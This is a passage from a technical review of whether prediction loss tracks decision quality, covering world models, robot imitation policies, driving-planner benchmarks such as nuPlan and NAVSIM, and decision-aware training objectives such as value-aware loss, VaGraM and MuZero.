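Wang and colleagues could calculate the weights from the true value function because their world is tiny. When they estimated the weights from data instead, about 40 per cent of the total weight went to irrelevant numbers, and the resulting measure did no better than total error. Giving the relevant numbers equal weights worked as well as using the calculated weights, so a correct list of the relevant numbers is enough. But adding just the colour to that list weakened the correlation among the 48 noise models from −0.98 to −0.45.

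Because the measure is still an average, it can be low even when the model predicts rare events badly. One model learned from 12,000 random moves, in which the agent hardly ever picked up the key. Its average error was small for every number it predicted. But when the agent picked up the key, the model predicted a value of 0.19 for "carrying the key", and the door opens in the model only above 0.5. Every planned route through the door therefore failed in the model, and the agent never reached the goal.

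Neither measure predicted success among the seven models in the main comparison that had learned from data. Both had a correlation of +0.43 with success, which is the wrong sign, though seven models are too few to support a firm conclusion. The model with the lowest decision-relevant error of all succeeded in 4 per cent of trials. Its training had ignored the irrelevant numbers completely, so its rollouts soon contained states unlike any in the data. The strong result therefore holds for artificial noise, but it is unclear how well decision-relevant error would rank the models that engineers train in practice.

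### A distance measure that stops working

A planner can fail even with accurate predictions of everything relevant if it scores them badly. Singh found an example on TwoRoom. More accurate checkpoints planned better when the goal was 25 frames ahead, but not when it was 100 frames ahead. At 100 frames, the least accurate of three checkpoints reached 80 per cent of the goals, although its one-step error was seven times that of the most accurate. The most accurate reached 26 per cent, and the developers' own reached 14 per cent.

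*The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (Singh, 2026), a follow-up, looked for the cause. The most accurate checkpoint still predicted well 75 steps ahead, where its error was less than a fifth of the error from assuming that nothing moves. Since the planner planned only 25 steps ahead, a failing predictor was unlikely to be the cause.

The fault lay in how the planner compared its options. It chose the actions whose predicted final embedding was closest to the embedding of the goal image. Singh measured how this distance between embeddings relates to true distance in the arena:

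| True distance (arena units) | Average distance between embeddings |
|---|---|
| 0–20 | 15.9 |
| 20–40 | 18.5 |
| 60–80 | 20.0 |
| 100–120 | 20.7 |
| 150–300 | 19.9 |

The measure is almost flat beyond about 80 units and falls beyond about 120, so a planner that starts far from the goal gets little guidance and can even improve its score by moving away. In 26 of the 37 failed runs, the dot finished farther from the goal than it started.

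Singh then replaced the distance measure and left the world model unchanged. The new measure was a small network trained on the recordings to estimate how many steps separate two images. Success on the distant goals rose from 26 to 98 per cent. A simpler measure, the straight-line distance between positions decoded from the embeddings, reached 88 per cent. The learned measure probably did better because it accounted for the wall. For pairs of points equally far apart, it gave a distance 24 per cent larger when the wall lay between them.

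Prediction accuracy seemed to matter again once the planner had a sensible measure. With decoded positions, the more accurate checkpoint reached 88 per cent of distant goals and the developers' less accurate one reached 70 per cent. With the learned measure, they reached 98 and 34 per cent, because the less accurate model's predicted embeddings drifted away from the real ones that the small network had mostly learned from. When a test finds no link between loss and return, the cause may therefore be a fault in the planner. Singh used only one simple task, with one training seed per checkpoint, and tried the new measures on only two of the checkpoints.

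### Programs that pass the test and lose the game

Rare events cause problems even when the predictor is a program that makes no errors on its test data. A language model can read the rules of a game and write a program that simulates it, which a planner then uses to choose moves. Developers usually accept the program once it reproduces every move in a sample of random games.

*When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) tested this check with a chess-like game on a 5-by-5 board. If neither side has won after 100 moves, a tie-break rule gives the win to the player with more pieces. The rule decides only about 2.5 per cent of games between random players, because they usually finish or blunder earlier. Competent players reach the limit much more often. In one measurement without the tie-break, 43 per cent of their games ran that long, compared with 3 per cent of random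 games.

If a rule decides a fraction r of random games, the chance that it decides none of N independent games is (1 − r)ᴺ. With r = 0.0253 and N = 40, a program without the tie-break would pass the check with a perfect score 36 per cent of the time.

To measure the effect of the omission, Aguilar Martín matched a planner that used the game without the tie-break against one that used the full rules. The planner without the tie-break won 40.4 per cent of the time, counting draws as half a win, compared with 49.5 per cent when both sides used the full rules. The difference of 9.1 points has a 95 per cent interval of 6.5 to 11.7. Aguilar Martín then had a language model write 20 programs from rules that left out the tie-break. Nine passed the check, all on samples that happened not to contain the tie-break, and their win rate was 15.4 points below that of the full rules.

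Checking more games would have helped expose the faulty program. If a rule comes up in a fraction r of random games, it takes about 3/r games to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it, or roughly 120 here. But a larger sample wouldn't have repaired the program. The language model failed to write the tie-break rule even with 54 real examples to learn from, although it did so at once when the instructions stated the rule.

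In smaller games with complete rules, however, programs that passed the check were also right about the positions that competent players reached. Aguilar Martín took a noughts and crosses program that had passed, tested it on all 5,478 reachable positions, and found no error that could affect play. A sampled check is riskier when skilled play leads to positions that the sample rarely includes.

### Studies in which loss does track return

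Some researchers have found a close relationship between loss and return. In *Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning in Single-Agent Games*, Tuyls, Madeka and colleagues (2023) trained networks to predict an expert's next move in eight Atari games and in NetHack, a long and difficult dungeon game. They then had each network play using its own predictions. In every game, average score rose along a smooth curve as loss fell.

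Several features of this study made loss more likely to track return. The networks ranged from 1,000 to 5 million parameters in Atari and from 200,000 to 200 million in NetHack, so they differed greatly in quality. Tuyls and colleagues also drew the curve through only the best network for each amount of computation, which left out networks that were too large or too small for that amount. All the data for a game came from a single expert. The games also award points often, so a slightly better imitation can earn a slightly better score. Finally, the predictor was itself the policy, so no planner could exploit its errors.

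*Probing the Impact of Scale on Data-Efficient, Generalist Transformer World Models* (Kim, 2026) found a similar link for world models. Kim trained models of different depths on recordings of 26 Atari games. In Amidar, models with 8 to 12 layers had the lowest validation loss, and deeper ones overfitted. For four games, Kim then trained policies entirely inside two of the models and tested them in the real game. In three of the four, the model with the lower validation loss produced the better policy, with clear differences over 16 trials. The exception was a game so simple that small models predicted it about as well as large ones.

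The conditions were good here too. The recordings progressed gradually from random to expert play, so they covered the states that a learning policy visits early on and those that a skilled one reaches. Kim used the same separate reward predictor with every world model of a given game, which removed one source of variation. Kim calls validation loss a robust proxy for policy learning, but four comparisons between pairs of models are weak evidence for that. They show that loss can detect a badly chosen model size, a much larger fault than the differences between Cheung and He's later checkpoints.

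Lower prediction loss can bring higher return up to a point and then stop helping. In *Latent Action Pretraining Through World Modeling* (2025), larger world models predicted video better and led to better robot policies up to 50 million parameters. Between 50 million and 100 million, the predictions kept improving but the success rate stayed at 91 per cent.

A strong correlation may also give an engineer little new information. In *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, Cowling (2026) trained four kinds of robot policy to imitate between 12 and 200 human demonstrations of picking up a ball. Cowling measured the error in 82 checkpoints' predicted actions on 25 unseen demonstrations, and compared it with success in 930 trials on a real arm. For the ACT policy, the rank correlation between error and success was −0.88. But more demonstrations both lower the error and raise success,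 and Cowling calculated that the number of demonstrations alone would produce a correlation of −0.89. Among ACT checkpoints trained on the same demonstrations, those with lower error did not succeed more often.

Across different kinds of policy, those with higher error tended to succeed more often. With 200 demonstrations, the correlation between error and success was +0.90. This is partly an artefact, since Cowling scored some policies on predictions further into the future than others. The main cause was that the policy with the lowest error succeeded in only 3 of 110 trials, because in 96 per cent of them the arm never moved. The error could not detect this failure because human demonstrators always move eventually, so the recordings contain no example of an arm that stays still for good. They do contain pauses before the first movement, when staying still is the correct prediction.

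Cutting these pauses from the training data raised success from 2 in 40 trials to 34 in 70, an increase that the error figures had given no sign of. Cowling also compared two policies with almost equal errors over the same number of future steps. One succeeded in 38 per cent of trials and the other in 73 per cent. In the trials where the arm started to move, the success rates were 71 and 73 per cent, so the similar errors reflected similar skill once the arm was moving.

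The training loss was even more misleading than the error in the actions. Every policy except ACT learns to remove noise that the training procedure adds to demonstrations, and its loss measures how well it does this at every noise level. Cowling followed two of these three policies through training. Their loss on unseen demonstrations rose to between two and five times its starting value, while the error in their actions held steady or fell by up to 29 per cent. Stopping at the lowest validation loss would have ended every one of these runs at the first saved checkpoint, a tenth of the way through training.

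Prediction error can be more informative when measured only where precision matters, such as the moment of grasping. *Critical Interval MSE* (2026) introduces such a measure, which tracked success better than ordinary squared error in simulated and real trials. It is meant for short tasks and for comparing similar policies, and it can wrongly penalise a policy that solves the task in a way the demonstrators never used. Because it still relies on recorded demonstrations, it would probably also fail to detect that an arm never starts to move.

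## Testing driving predictors in closed loop

Cowling's error figures didn't reveal the motionless arm because they came from an open-loop test, which uses recordings, so the policy's actions have no consequences. In a closed-loop test, each action changes what the policy observes next. Research on self-driving cars has compared the two in detail, because recordings of driving are plentiful and crashing real cars to test a policy is too dangerous.

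### Modules that pass their own tests

A traditional driving system runs several modules in sequence. Perception finds other road users in the camera and laser data, forecasting predicts where they will go, and planning chooses a path for the next few seconds. A controller then turns the path into steering, throttle and braking. Newer "end-to-end" systems use one network to produce a path from images.

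In such a stack, a module can do better on its unit test while the car drives worse. Suppose an old detector misses 3 per cent of cars, all of them parked far away, and a new one misses 2 per cent, including some directly ahead. The new detector has the better score but causes more crashes. Errors in two modules can also cancel out. If the old detector placed cars half a metre too close, engineers may have tuned the planner to leave a smaller gap. With an accurate detector, the same planner will stop half a metre closer to the car in front.

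### Steering error and completed trips

In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) trained 45 networks to predict the steering angle from camera images in CARLA, a driving simulator. They measured each network's squared error on recordings and the share of 25 trips it completed. In a town and weather absent from the training data, the correlation between error and success had an absolute value of only 0.39 among the better half of the networks.

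Adding to the recordings images from cameras pointing 30 degrees to the left and right raised the correlation to 0.77. These images resemble what a car sees when it has strayed off course, so they test whether the network can recover.

Changing the error measure also helped. Codevilla and colleagues counted the frames in which the steering was wrong by more than a tenth of the correct angle. In 12 comparisons between training settings, the best driver had the lowest error 10 times by this measure and 6 times by squared error. Random guessing would have identified the best driver nearly 5 times on average.

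They also compared two networks with similar errors. One crashed in every trial, usually because it turned at the wrong moment or in the wrong direction, while the other completed most of its trips.

### Scoring a detector by its effect on the plan

Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, proposed a score for perception that depends on what the car would do. They trained a planner on nuScenes, a set of 1,000 recorded driving scenes, to output a probability for each position the car might reach over the next four seconds. To score a detector, they run the planner once on the true objects and once on the detected ones, and compare the two plans:

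PKL = Σ_Δ D_KL( p(x_{t+Δ} | true objects) ‖ p(x_{t+Δ} | detected objects) )

Here x is the car's position, Δ runs over the future time steps, and D_KL is the KL divergence. Suppose that on a clear road the planner gives a 90 per cent probability to driving on and 10 per cent to braking. If the detector reports a car ahead that doesn't exist, the two probabilities might swap, which gives a divergence of 0.8 × ln 9 ≈ 1.76. A false detection 30 metres behind would probably leave the plan unchanged and give a divergence of zero, although the standard detection score penalises the two mistakes almost equally.

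Philion and colleagues showed people 75 scenes in which the two scores ranked different sets of mistakes as more dangerous. In 79 per cent of 730 responses, people agreed with the planner-based score. The study measured human opinion rather than driving, and some comments suggested that respondents had misunderstood the task. *Control-Aware Prediction Objectives for Autonomous Driving* (2022) applied a similar idea to forecasting and tested its effect on control in a driving simulator.

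Any such score depends on the planner used to compute it. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) therefore recommends comparing only scores computed with the same planner.

### Reversed rankings in nuPlan

The clearest conflict between the two kinds of test comes from nuPlan, a simulator built on 1,300 hours of recorded driving. It gives planners the true positions of all road users, so perception errors play no part. The open-loop score measures how closely a planner's eight-second forecast matches the human driver's path. The closed-loop score lets the planner drive for 15 seconds and covers collisions, leaving the road, progress and comfort. Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, compared planners on both, with simulated traffic that reacts to the car:

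| Planner | Type | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Open | learned | 86 | 54 |
| GC-PGP | learned | 83 | 55 |
| Urban Driver | learned | 82 | 50 |
| PlanCNN | learned | 64 | 72 |
| PDM-Closed | rules | 42 | 92 |
| IDM | rules | 38 | 77 |

The rank correlation between the two columns is −0.77. In one scene, IDM, which follows a lane and keeps its distance from the car in front, chose a different lane from the human. It drove safely but got a poor open-loop score. PDM-Open predicted the human's lane correctly, but its small errors accumulated once it was driving, and it left the road.

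Dauner and colleagues then showed that the open-loop score can double without any change in the driving. nuPlan's controller uses only the first two seconds of each plan. They let a learned network adjust PDM-Closed's plan beyond that point. The open-loop score rose from 42 to 84, while the closed-loop score stayed at 92. When the network could adjust the first two seconds as well, the open-loop score rose to 87 and the closed-loop score fell to 58.

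### Driving without cameras

A model can even score well in open-loop tests without seeing the road. *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2023) describes a small network, Ego-MLP, whose only inputs were the car's speed, acceleration and rate of turn, and a command such as "turn left". On nuScenes, its planned path was on average 0.35 metres from the human driver's. UniAD and VAD, two well-known models that also use cameras, were off by 0.46 and 0.37 metres when they received the same information about the car's motion.

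VAD hardly used its cameras for planning. When Li and colleagues gave it blank images, it could no longer detect anything, but its planning error rose only from 0.37 to 0.46 metres. When they left the images unchanged and halved the speed reading, the error rose to 3.19 metres. VAD could plan with so little use of its cameras partly because 73.9 per cent of nuScenes is driving straight ahead, where continuing as before is nearly always right.

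Li and colleagues exposed a weakness in Ego-MLP by counting how often planned paths hit the kerb. Its rate was 2.9 per cent, compared with 1.6 per cent for UniAD. UniAD has an optional last step that moves the planned path away from other road users. This step cut collisions with them from 0.62 to 0.51 per cent but raised kerb collisions from 1.7 to 7.8 per cent.

### Why recordings mislead

The human's path is only one of several good ones. Suppose half of all drivers pass an obstacle 2 metres to the left and half pass it 2 metres to the right. A planner that always goes left has an average squared error of (0² + 4²)/2 = 8. One that drives straight into the obstacle has an error of 2² = 4, so it scores better on the open-loop test.

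Errors also do not accumulate in an open-loop test, because the test returns the car to the human's position before every new prediction. A planner that drifts 5 centimetres per step is never more than a few centimetres out. In closed loop, the same planner is 2 metres off after 40 steps and may see views that its training data did not contain. Open-loop tests can also reward a model for continuing a slowdown that already shows in the recorded speed and acceleration, but in closed loop there is no human braking for it to copy.

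Finally, an average hides rare mistakes. A planner that is off by 0.30 metres in 999 frames and by 10 metres in one has an average error of 0.31 metres. This planner scores better than one that is always off by 0.35 metres, even though its one large error may be a crash.

*Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* (2026) also points out that a plan can be close to the human's path and still be hard for the car's controller to follow. *Model-Based Policy Adaptation for Closed-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes the whole gap as an objective mismatch, since training minimises the error in imitating a driver while the goal is a high return over a long drive.

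Some researchers still defend open-loop tests. *End-to-End Autonomous Driving without Costly Modularization and 3D Manual Annotation* (2024) argues that the problem is the choice of test data and error measures, not the open-loop method. Codevilla and colleagues' improvement from 0.39 to 0.77 supports this. Evidence also suggests that the two kinds of test agree when models share a design. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025), a Waymo team scaled up a single architecture and found that closed-loop failures fell along a power law as training computation grew, much as the open-loop loss did. Like the Atari and NetHack networks, these models differed mainly in size. Dauner and colleagues compared planners that work in quite different ways, so the Waymo result doesn't contradict theirs.

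### Between log replay and full simulation

Full simulation is slow, and its images may look unlike real ones. *NAVSIM* (2024) offers a compromise. The planner receives one real recorded moment and commits to a four-second path. A simple overhead simulation then moves the car along that path while other road users repeat their recorded movements. The score for each scene is:

Score = no collision × stays on road × (5 × progress + 5 × safe time gap + 2 × comfort)/12

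Every term lies between 0 and 1. A safe, comfortable plan that makes 80 per cent of the possible progress scores (4 + 5 + 2)/12 = 0.92, whichever lane it uses. A plan that causes a collision with another vehicle scores 0.

NAVSIM's developers also removed scenes that were too easy. Before the removal, a car that kept its speed and direction scored 79 per cent, against 91 per cent for humans. Afterwards it scored 22 per cent, against 95 per cent for humans. Across 151 planners, the NAVSIM score correlated with nuPlan's closed-loop score better than nuPlan's own open-loop score did. But in NAVSIM the planner never has to deal with the results of its own errors.

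Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, added a second stage, now part of NAVSIM v2. Before testing, they render camera views from positions around the point the human driver reached after four seconds. The planner plans again from each view, and the views nearest the end of its first plan count most. The final score is the product of the two stages' scores.

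Across 83 planners, this score had a correlation of 0.89 with nuPlan's closed-loop score, compared with 0.83 for a single stage. It needed about 13 plans per scene, while nuPlan needed 80. These planners received true positions instead of images, so the correlation doesn't cover perception. Cao and colleagues checked the images separately with one camera-based planner. Replacing real images with rendered ones at the original position lowered its score from 62.3 to 61.0. Moving to the second-stage positions lowered it to 44.2, so most of the drop came from unfamiliar situations rather than poor images.

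All the views exist before the test begins, so, as *LaWanle* (2026) notes, the planner still never sees a view that its own plan produced. Cao and colleagues do not claim that their score predicts performance on real roads.

### How well the compromise predicts closed-loop driving

In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) collected published results for methods tested on both NAVSIM and Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark in CARLA. For the eight methods with complete data, the rank correlation between scores on the two benchmarks was 0.90. In a separate comparison of seven methods, distance from the human driver's path did not correlate significantly with closed-loop driving performance.

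The correlation of 0.90 is high largely because the weaker methods came last on both benchmarks. Among the five methods with the highest NAVSIM scores, the rank correlation is 0.60. One of these, SafeDrive, had the best collision score of all eight and came third on NAVSIM but fifth on Bench2Drive. Wang, Jiang and colleagues attribute this to overcautious driving, which Bench2Drive penalises more heavily. *Lao Siji* (2026) finds that near-human NAVSIM scores reflect closed-loop ability only weakly. NAVSIM therefore looks useful for rejecting poor planners but is much less reliable for choosing among the best.

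### Errors in the simulator

Closed-loop tests are also imperfect predictors of real driving. In nuPlan, even the recorded human path scores only 80 when the simulated traffic reacts. The simulated cars follow the same rules as the IDM planner, and nuPlan's developers acknowledge in *Towards learning-based planning* (2024) that this may favour the planner.

*Comfortably Stuck* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues, 2026) found a more serious fault in Bench2Drive. The benchmark's controller often replaced a model's steering with steering towards the next point on the route. Turning this off on a ten-route subset lowered UniAD's score from 53.4 to 19.8 but left VAD's at about 52. A car that ignored its sensors and followed the route at constant speed scored 48.6. The benchmark's comfort score was also faulty, since across eight models it correlated at 0.97 with the time a car spent standing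 still.

These faults also affect the correlation of 0.90, which was measured against Bench2Drive results. UniAD already came last on both benchmarks, so lowering its score would not change the ranking. But Aghajanzadeh and colleagues tested the steering correction only on UniAD and VAD, so its effect on the other seven methods is unknown.

However, researchers can find and remove a simulator's errors, whereas correcting an open-loop score cannot show how the car would handle the results of its own actions. For example, researchers can check nuPlan's possible bias towards IDM by having the other cars replay their recorded movements instead of following IDM's rules. IDM still scores 76 in that test, compared with 50 for PDM-Open. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, recommends using at least one test based on real recordings and one closed-loop test with reactive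 traffic, which guards against faults specific to either.

Learned simulators themselves need validation. Some reconstruct recorded scenes. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) argues that these simulators struggle with situations that differ greatly from the recording, and presents a world model that generates the images instead. Waymo (2026) has announced a similar model for simulating rare events, such as a vehicle driving the wrong way. According to Martechvibe, a trade publication, the announcement gave no benchmark comparisons or independent validation data.

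*Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) reports two checks on a simulator of this kind. The recorded human path completed all 90 test events, so every event was passable. The researchers also passed real camera frames through the simulator and compared the resulting plans with those from the original images. The plans' endpoints differed by a median of 0.15 metres, and the decision to go or stop agreed in 99.0 per cent of frames. This is good evidence that the simulator's images do not cause failures, but it does not show that a model that fails in the simulator would also fail on the road.

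Testing whether closed-loop simulation matches real driving requires the same events in simulation and on the road. *Sim2Val* (2025) took events from road tests, replayed the first two seconds and simulated the next eight in closed loop. It reports a high correlation between simulated and real measures, such as how well the car kept to its lane, and uses the simulated results to make estimates from road data more precise.

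Matched runs can also show which of a simulator's outputs to trust. *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (2026) compared a simulated car with a real one during a stunt turn driven in reverse at low speed. The greatest angle between the car's heading and its direction of travel was about 85 degrees in simulation and 87.6 in reality. But peak sideways acceleration was between 3.5 and 11 times too high in the simulator, and body roll was only about a tenth of the real value. Neither set of data alone would have revealed these errors.

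## Choosing a training objective that reflects the decision

Joseph and colleagues kept a plate upright in flowing water by changing only the criterion they used to fit its model. This was an early case of decision-aware learning, in which the training loss reflects how a model's errors affect the decisions that depend on it. Wei and colleagues reviewed 46 papers on the subject and sorted the methods into four groups:

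- Distribution correction gives more weight to the training data that matter most to the policy.
- Value equivalence trains the model to predict how much the next state is worth, instead of the state itself.
- Control as inference derives a single objective for the model and the policy.
- Differentiable planning adjusts the model according to how well the resulting plans turn out.

Training a model by maximum likelihood requires only recorded transitions, but a decision-aware loss also requires a policy, a value function or a planner, which the agent usually has to learn from the same data. This extra requirement causes most of the difficulties described below.

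### Giving more weight to useful data

The smallest change is to keep the ordinary loss but weight some data points more than others. Lambert and colleagues multiplied the loss on each cart-pole transition by a weight proportional to e⁻ᵈ, where d is the transition's distance from the nearest point of an expert run. A transition 2 units away counts about 14 per cent as much as one on the expert's path. They sampled 25 million transitions from the whole state space, measured their distances from the 200 points of the run, and drew training sets of 10 to 2,500 points.

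The weights raised the average reward when the training set was small, but made results more variable when the set was large. Models trained only on transitions very near the expert's path also controlled the cart worse, because they could not handle small departures from it.

This method requires a near-optimal trajectory before training starts, and an engineer who already has one may have little need for the model. Lambert and colleagues call the method impractical when the best trajectory is unknown, and suggest estimating the trajectory and the weights together as learning proceeds.

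Distribution-correction methods avoid the problem by giving more weight to data that resemble the current policy's behaviour. The weight is often how frequently the current policy reaches a state and action, divided by how frequently that pair occurs in the data. If the robot that turned left 99 per cent of the time adopts a policy that always turns right, each recorded right turn gets a weight of 1/0.01 = 100 and each left turn a weight of zero. With 1,000 recorded turns, the model then learns from only about ten. If the old policy never turned right, reweighting cannot help because the data contain no right turns. The agent also has to estimate the ratio.

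Even so, Wei and colleagues report that AMPL, a method of this kind for agents that learn from fixed recordings, beat several established methods on most tasks in a standard benchmark. They also report that the weights were crucial to its performance.

### Matching the value of the next state

A larger change is to stop scoring the predicted state and score its value instead. Farahmand, Barreto and Nikovski (2017), in *Value-Aware Loss Function for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, argued that likelihood asks for more than the agent needs, because it ignores the structure of the decision problem. Their approach penalises the squared difference in expected next-state value:

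Value-aware loss = E[(E_real[V(s′)] − E_model[V(s′)])²]

The outer average is over recorded states and actions, and V is the value function. In practice, the value of the recorded next state replaces the real expectation. A model with zero loss gives the same Bellman update as the real environment for that V, so it is value-equivalent for that one function.

The true value function is unknown, however. The 2017 method guards against the worst case in a whole set of possible value functions, which is hard to compute when they are neural networks. Farahmand (2018), in *Iterative Value-Aware Model Learning*, replaced the worst case with the agent's current estimate. The procedure has four steps:

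1. Collect transitions from the real environment.
2. Fit the model to the value-aware loss, using the current V.
3. Update V using the fitted model.
4. Derive a new policy from V and repeat.

Farahmand proved a bound on the error of the resulting policy, but the method ran into trouble when others tried it with neural networks.

A small case shows both its appeal and the trouble. A robot in a corridor has to reach a charging dock at x = 0. Its state consists of its position x and the brightness of the lamps, b, and the value of a state is 10 − |x|. After some action, the robot is really at x = −2 with b = 50, a state worth 8. Three models make different mistakes:

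| Model predicts | Squared error | Value-aware loss | VaGraM loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = −2, b = 60 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| x = −1, b = 50 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x = +2, b = 50 | 16 | 0 | 16 |

The value-aware loss rightly ignores the error in brightness. But it also gives a perfect score to the third model, which puts the robot on the wrong side of the dock, because both positions have the same value. If the agent later learns that the right-hand side is a dead end, the value there drops and the model's prediction no longer has the correct value.

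Voelcker, Liao and colleagues (2022), in *Value Gradient Weighted Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found that training often cannot recover from such a solution. They also found that an untrained model may predict states far outside the data, where the value function is meaningless and can match the right value by accident. Their own loss, VaGraM, is an ordinary squared error with each number in the state weighted by the slope of the value function:

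VaGraM loss = Σⱼ (∂V/∂sⱼ)² (ŝ′ⱼ − s′ⱼ)²

Here ŝ′ is the predicted next state, s′ is the recorded one, and the slope of V is taken at s′. VaGraM therefore never evaluates V at a predicted state, and if no slope is zero, its only minimum is at the recorded state. In the corridor, the slope is 1 for position and 0 for brightness, so VaGraM gives no weight to errors in the lamps' brightness but penalises the third model.

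On a simulated pendulum with neural networks, the original value-aware loss diverged, while VaGraM and plain squared error reached about the same solution. On harder simulated robots, VaGraM matched a leading likelihood-based method. It outperformed likelihood training when the model was small or when the researchers added irrelevant variables to the state, as expected if its benefit comes from saving model capacity. Choosing the right data may matter at least as much. According to Wei and colleagues, TOM, a distribution-correction method, outperformed VaGraM in all but one of the environments where TOM's developers compared the two.

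### Predicting only reward, value and policy

MuZero, which DeepMind published in 2020, does not predict observations. One network turns the board or screen into an embedding, and another updates the embedding for each action. The model then predicts the reward, the value and the probability of each possible next move.

To train it, the agent unrolls the model along a recorded sequence of actions and adds up three errors at every step. The predicted reward should match the recorded reward, and the predicted move probabilities should match how often a tree search favoured each move. The predicted value should match a target built from the next b recorded rewards and a value estimate for the state after them:

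Value target = r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᵇ⁻¹r_b + γᵇV(s_b)

The value target adds the discounted rewards from b steps to the discounted value of the state reached after them. With b = 2, rewards of 1 and 0, a discount factor γ = 0.9 and a later state worth 10, the target is 1 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.9² × 10 = 9.1. Farahmand's value-aware loss trains only the model, while MuZero's loss trains the model and the value function together.

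MuZero played Go, chess and shogi at least as well as the earlier AlphaZero, which was given the rules. But where rewards are rare, nearly all the early targets are alike and the model has little to learn from. Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models*, note that several later systems therefore added an auxiliary loss for predicting the next embedding, which lets the model learn how the environment behaves before the value function is accurate.

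### One objective for the model and the policy

Although MuZero's model learns from values, its model and its search still optimise different things. Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues (2021), in *Mismatched No More*, proposed a single objective that both the model and the policy try to increase. They treat the return of a run as the probability that the run solved the task, and infer what successful runs look like, which places the method in the control-as-inference group. The result is a lower bound on the logarithm of the real expected return J(π):

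log J(π) ≥ E_model[Σₜ γᵗ r̃ₜ]

r̃ₜ = (1 − γ) log rₜ + log(p/q) − (1 − γ) log(1 − γ)

The expectation is over rollouts in the model, and rewards must be positive. Here p and q are the probabilities of the next state in reality and in the model, respectively. The two sides are equal if the model is exact and every step brings the same reward. The term log(p/q) penalizes the policy for using transitions that are more likely in the model than in reality.

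Since p is unknown, a classifier learns to distinguish real transitions from the model's and outputs the probability C that a transition is real. Then log(C/(1 − C)) estimates log(p/q). A transition that looks equally likely to be real or modelled has C = 0.5 and receives no penalty. If the model lets a robot pass through a wall and the classifier gives that step C = 0.01, the penalty is about 4.6.

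Training alternates between updating the policy on model rollouts with the adjusted rewards and updating the model to produce transitions that the classifier labels as real and that lead to valuable states. The agent occasionally collects new real data.

The resulting model is optimistic by design. In a 10-by-10 grid where random pushes moved the agent in every direction equally often, the learned model predicted pushes towards the goal. The agent solved the task faster than a standard method that had the true model, probably because the optimism made the goal easier to find. In another grid, Eysenbach and colleagues forced the model to treat each 3-by-3 block of cells alike, so it could not represent walls properly. The agent still reached the goal with the full method, but without the classifier term it tried to walk through a wall.

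The robot experiments support the theory less strongly. The classifier term discourages the policy from visiting states where the model is inaccurate, which are often the ones it needs to explore, and including the term lowered performance. Eysenbach and colleagues therefore left it out of the policy's reward, so the lower bound, which also requires a perfect classifier, no longer applies. This version matched a likelihood-trained baseline on three walking and running tasks and beat it on four tasks with a robotic hand. These results show that the new way of training the model can help, but they don't test the joint objective.

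### Differentiating through the planner

The most direct approach treats the planner as part of the network and adjusts the model's parameters to improve the result of planning. For example, suppose a heater on setting a warms a room by a degrees and the people in the room add 2, for a total of a + 2 degrees. The engineer's model is "warming = θa", which leaves out the heat from the people. In the records, the room warmed by 3, 4 and 5 degrees on settings 1, 2 and 3.

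Least squares gives θ = 26/14 ≈ 1.86. To warm the room by 10 degrees, the planner divides 10 by 1.86 and chooses a setting of 5.4, which warms it by only 7.4. In general, the room warms by 10/θ + 2 degrees, which rises as θ falls. Training on the outcome therefore lowers θ to 1.25, where the planner chooses a setting of 8 and the room warms by exactly 10. The mean squared error on the records rises from 0.57 to 2.29.

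The improvement is specific to the target. If the engineer next wants 4 degrees, the retrained model misses by 1.2 degrees and the least-squares model by 0.15. Training also requires an estimate of how the real outcome responds to a change of setting, which may take a robot many trials to obtain.

Optimal Model Design, one of the methods that Wei and colleagues describe, avoids the extra trials. It solves the task inside the model to get a value for each action, measures how far those values are from satisfying the Bellman equation on recorded transitions, and changes the model to reduce that error. Like VaGraM, it beat likelihood training when the model was small or the state contained distracting numbers, in tests on the cart-pole and one simulated robot. Another method passes the gradient through a planner that searches over action sequences. It matched Dreamer, a predecessor of Dreamer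 4, on two tasks with about a tenth as much real experience.

TreeQN builds a short look-ahead search into its network. Searching three steps ahead instead of one improved its performance in a box-pushing game but made no visible difference in Atari games. Lambert and colleagues think such methods solve the mismatch exactly in theory but have proved hard to scale to complex systems.

### Regret in one-shot decisions

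Many decisions involve no sequence of states. A firm forecasts costs, solves an optimisation problem once and acts on the answer. Elmachtoub and Grigas, who studied such problems in operations research, trained forecasts on regret, the extra cost of acting on the forecast instead of the truth:

Regret = true cost of the option chosen − true cost of the best option

In the two-route example, forecast A has a regret of 1, while forecast B has a regret of 0 despite its much larger squared error.

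Regret is hard to train on because a small change in a forecast usually leaves the decision, and hence the regret, unchanged. The slope is then zero, so it gives no direction for adjusting the forecast. Elmachtoub and Grigas therefore derived a substitute loss that is never below the regret and has a useful slope. For these two routes, it reduces to max(0, 1 − 2g), where g is the forecast for the second route minus the forecast for the first. Forecast A has g = −0.5 and a loss of 2, which training lowers by raising the second forecast relative to the first. Forecast B has g = 10 and a loss of 0.

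Regret also depends on the available options, and adding the train to this example makes forecast B the worse of the two. Wei and colleagues excluded this line of work from their four groups because it does not concern sequential decisions, but differentiable planning applies a similar idea over many steps.

### Favouring models in which the goal looks reachable

An agent that gathers its own data learns only about the actions it takes. Suppose a driver's usual road takes 30 minutes, and the driver's model predicts 40 minutes for a new road that really takes 20. The driver always takes the usual road, so the model can reach the minimum prediction loss on the collected data without correcting its estimate for the new road.

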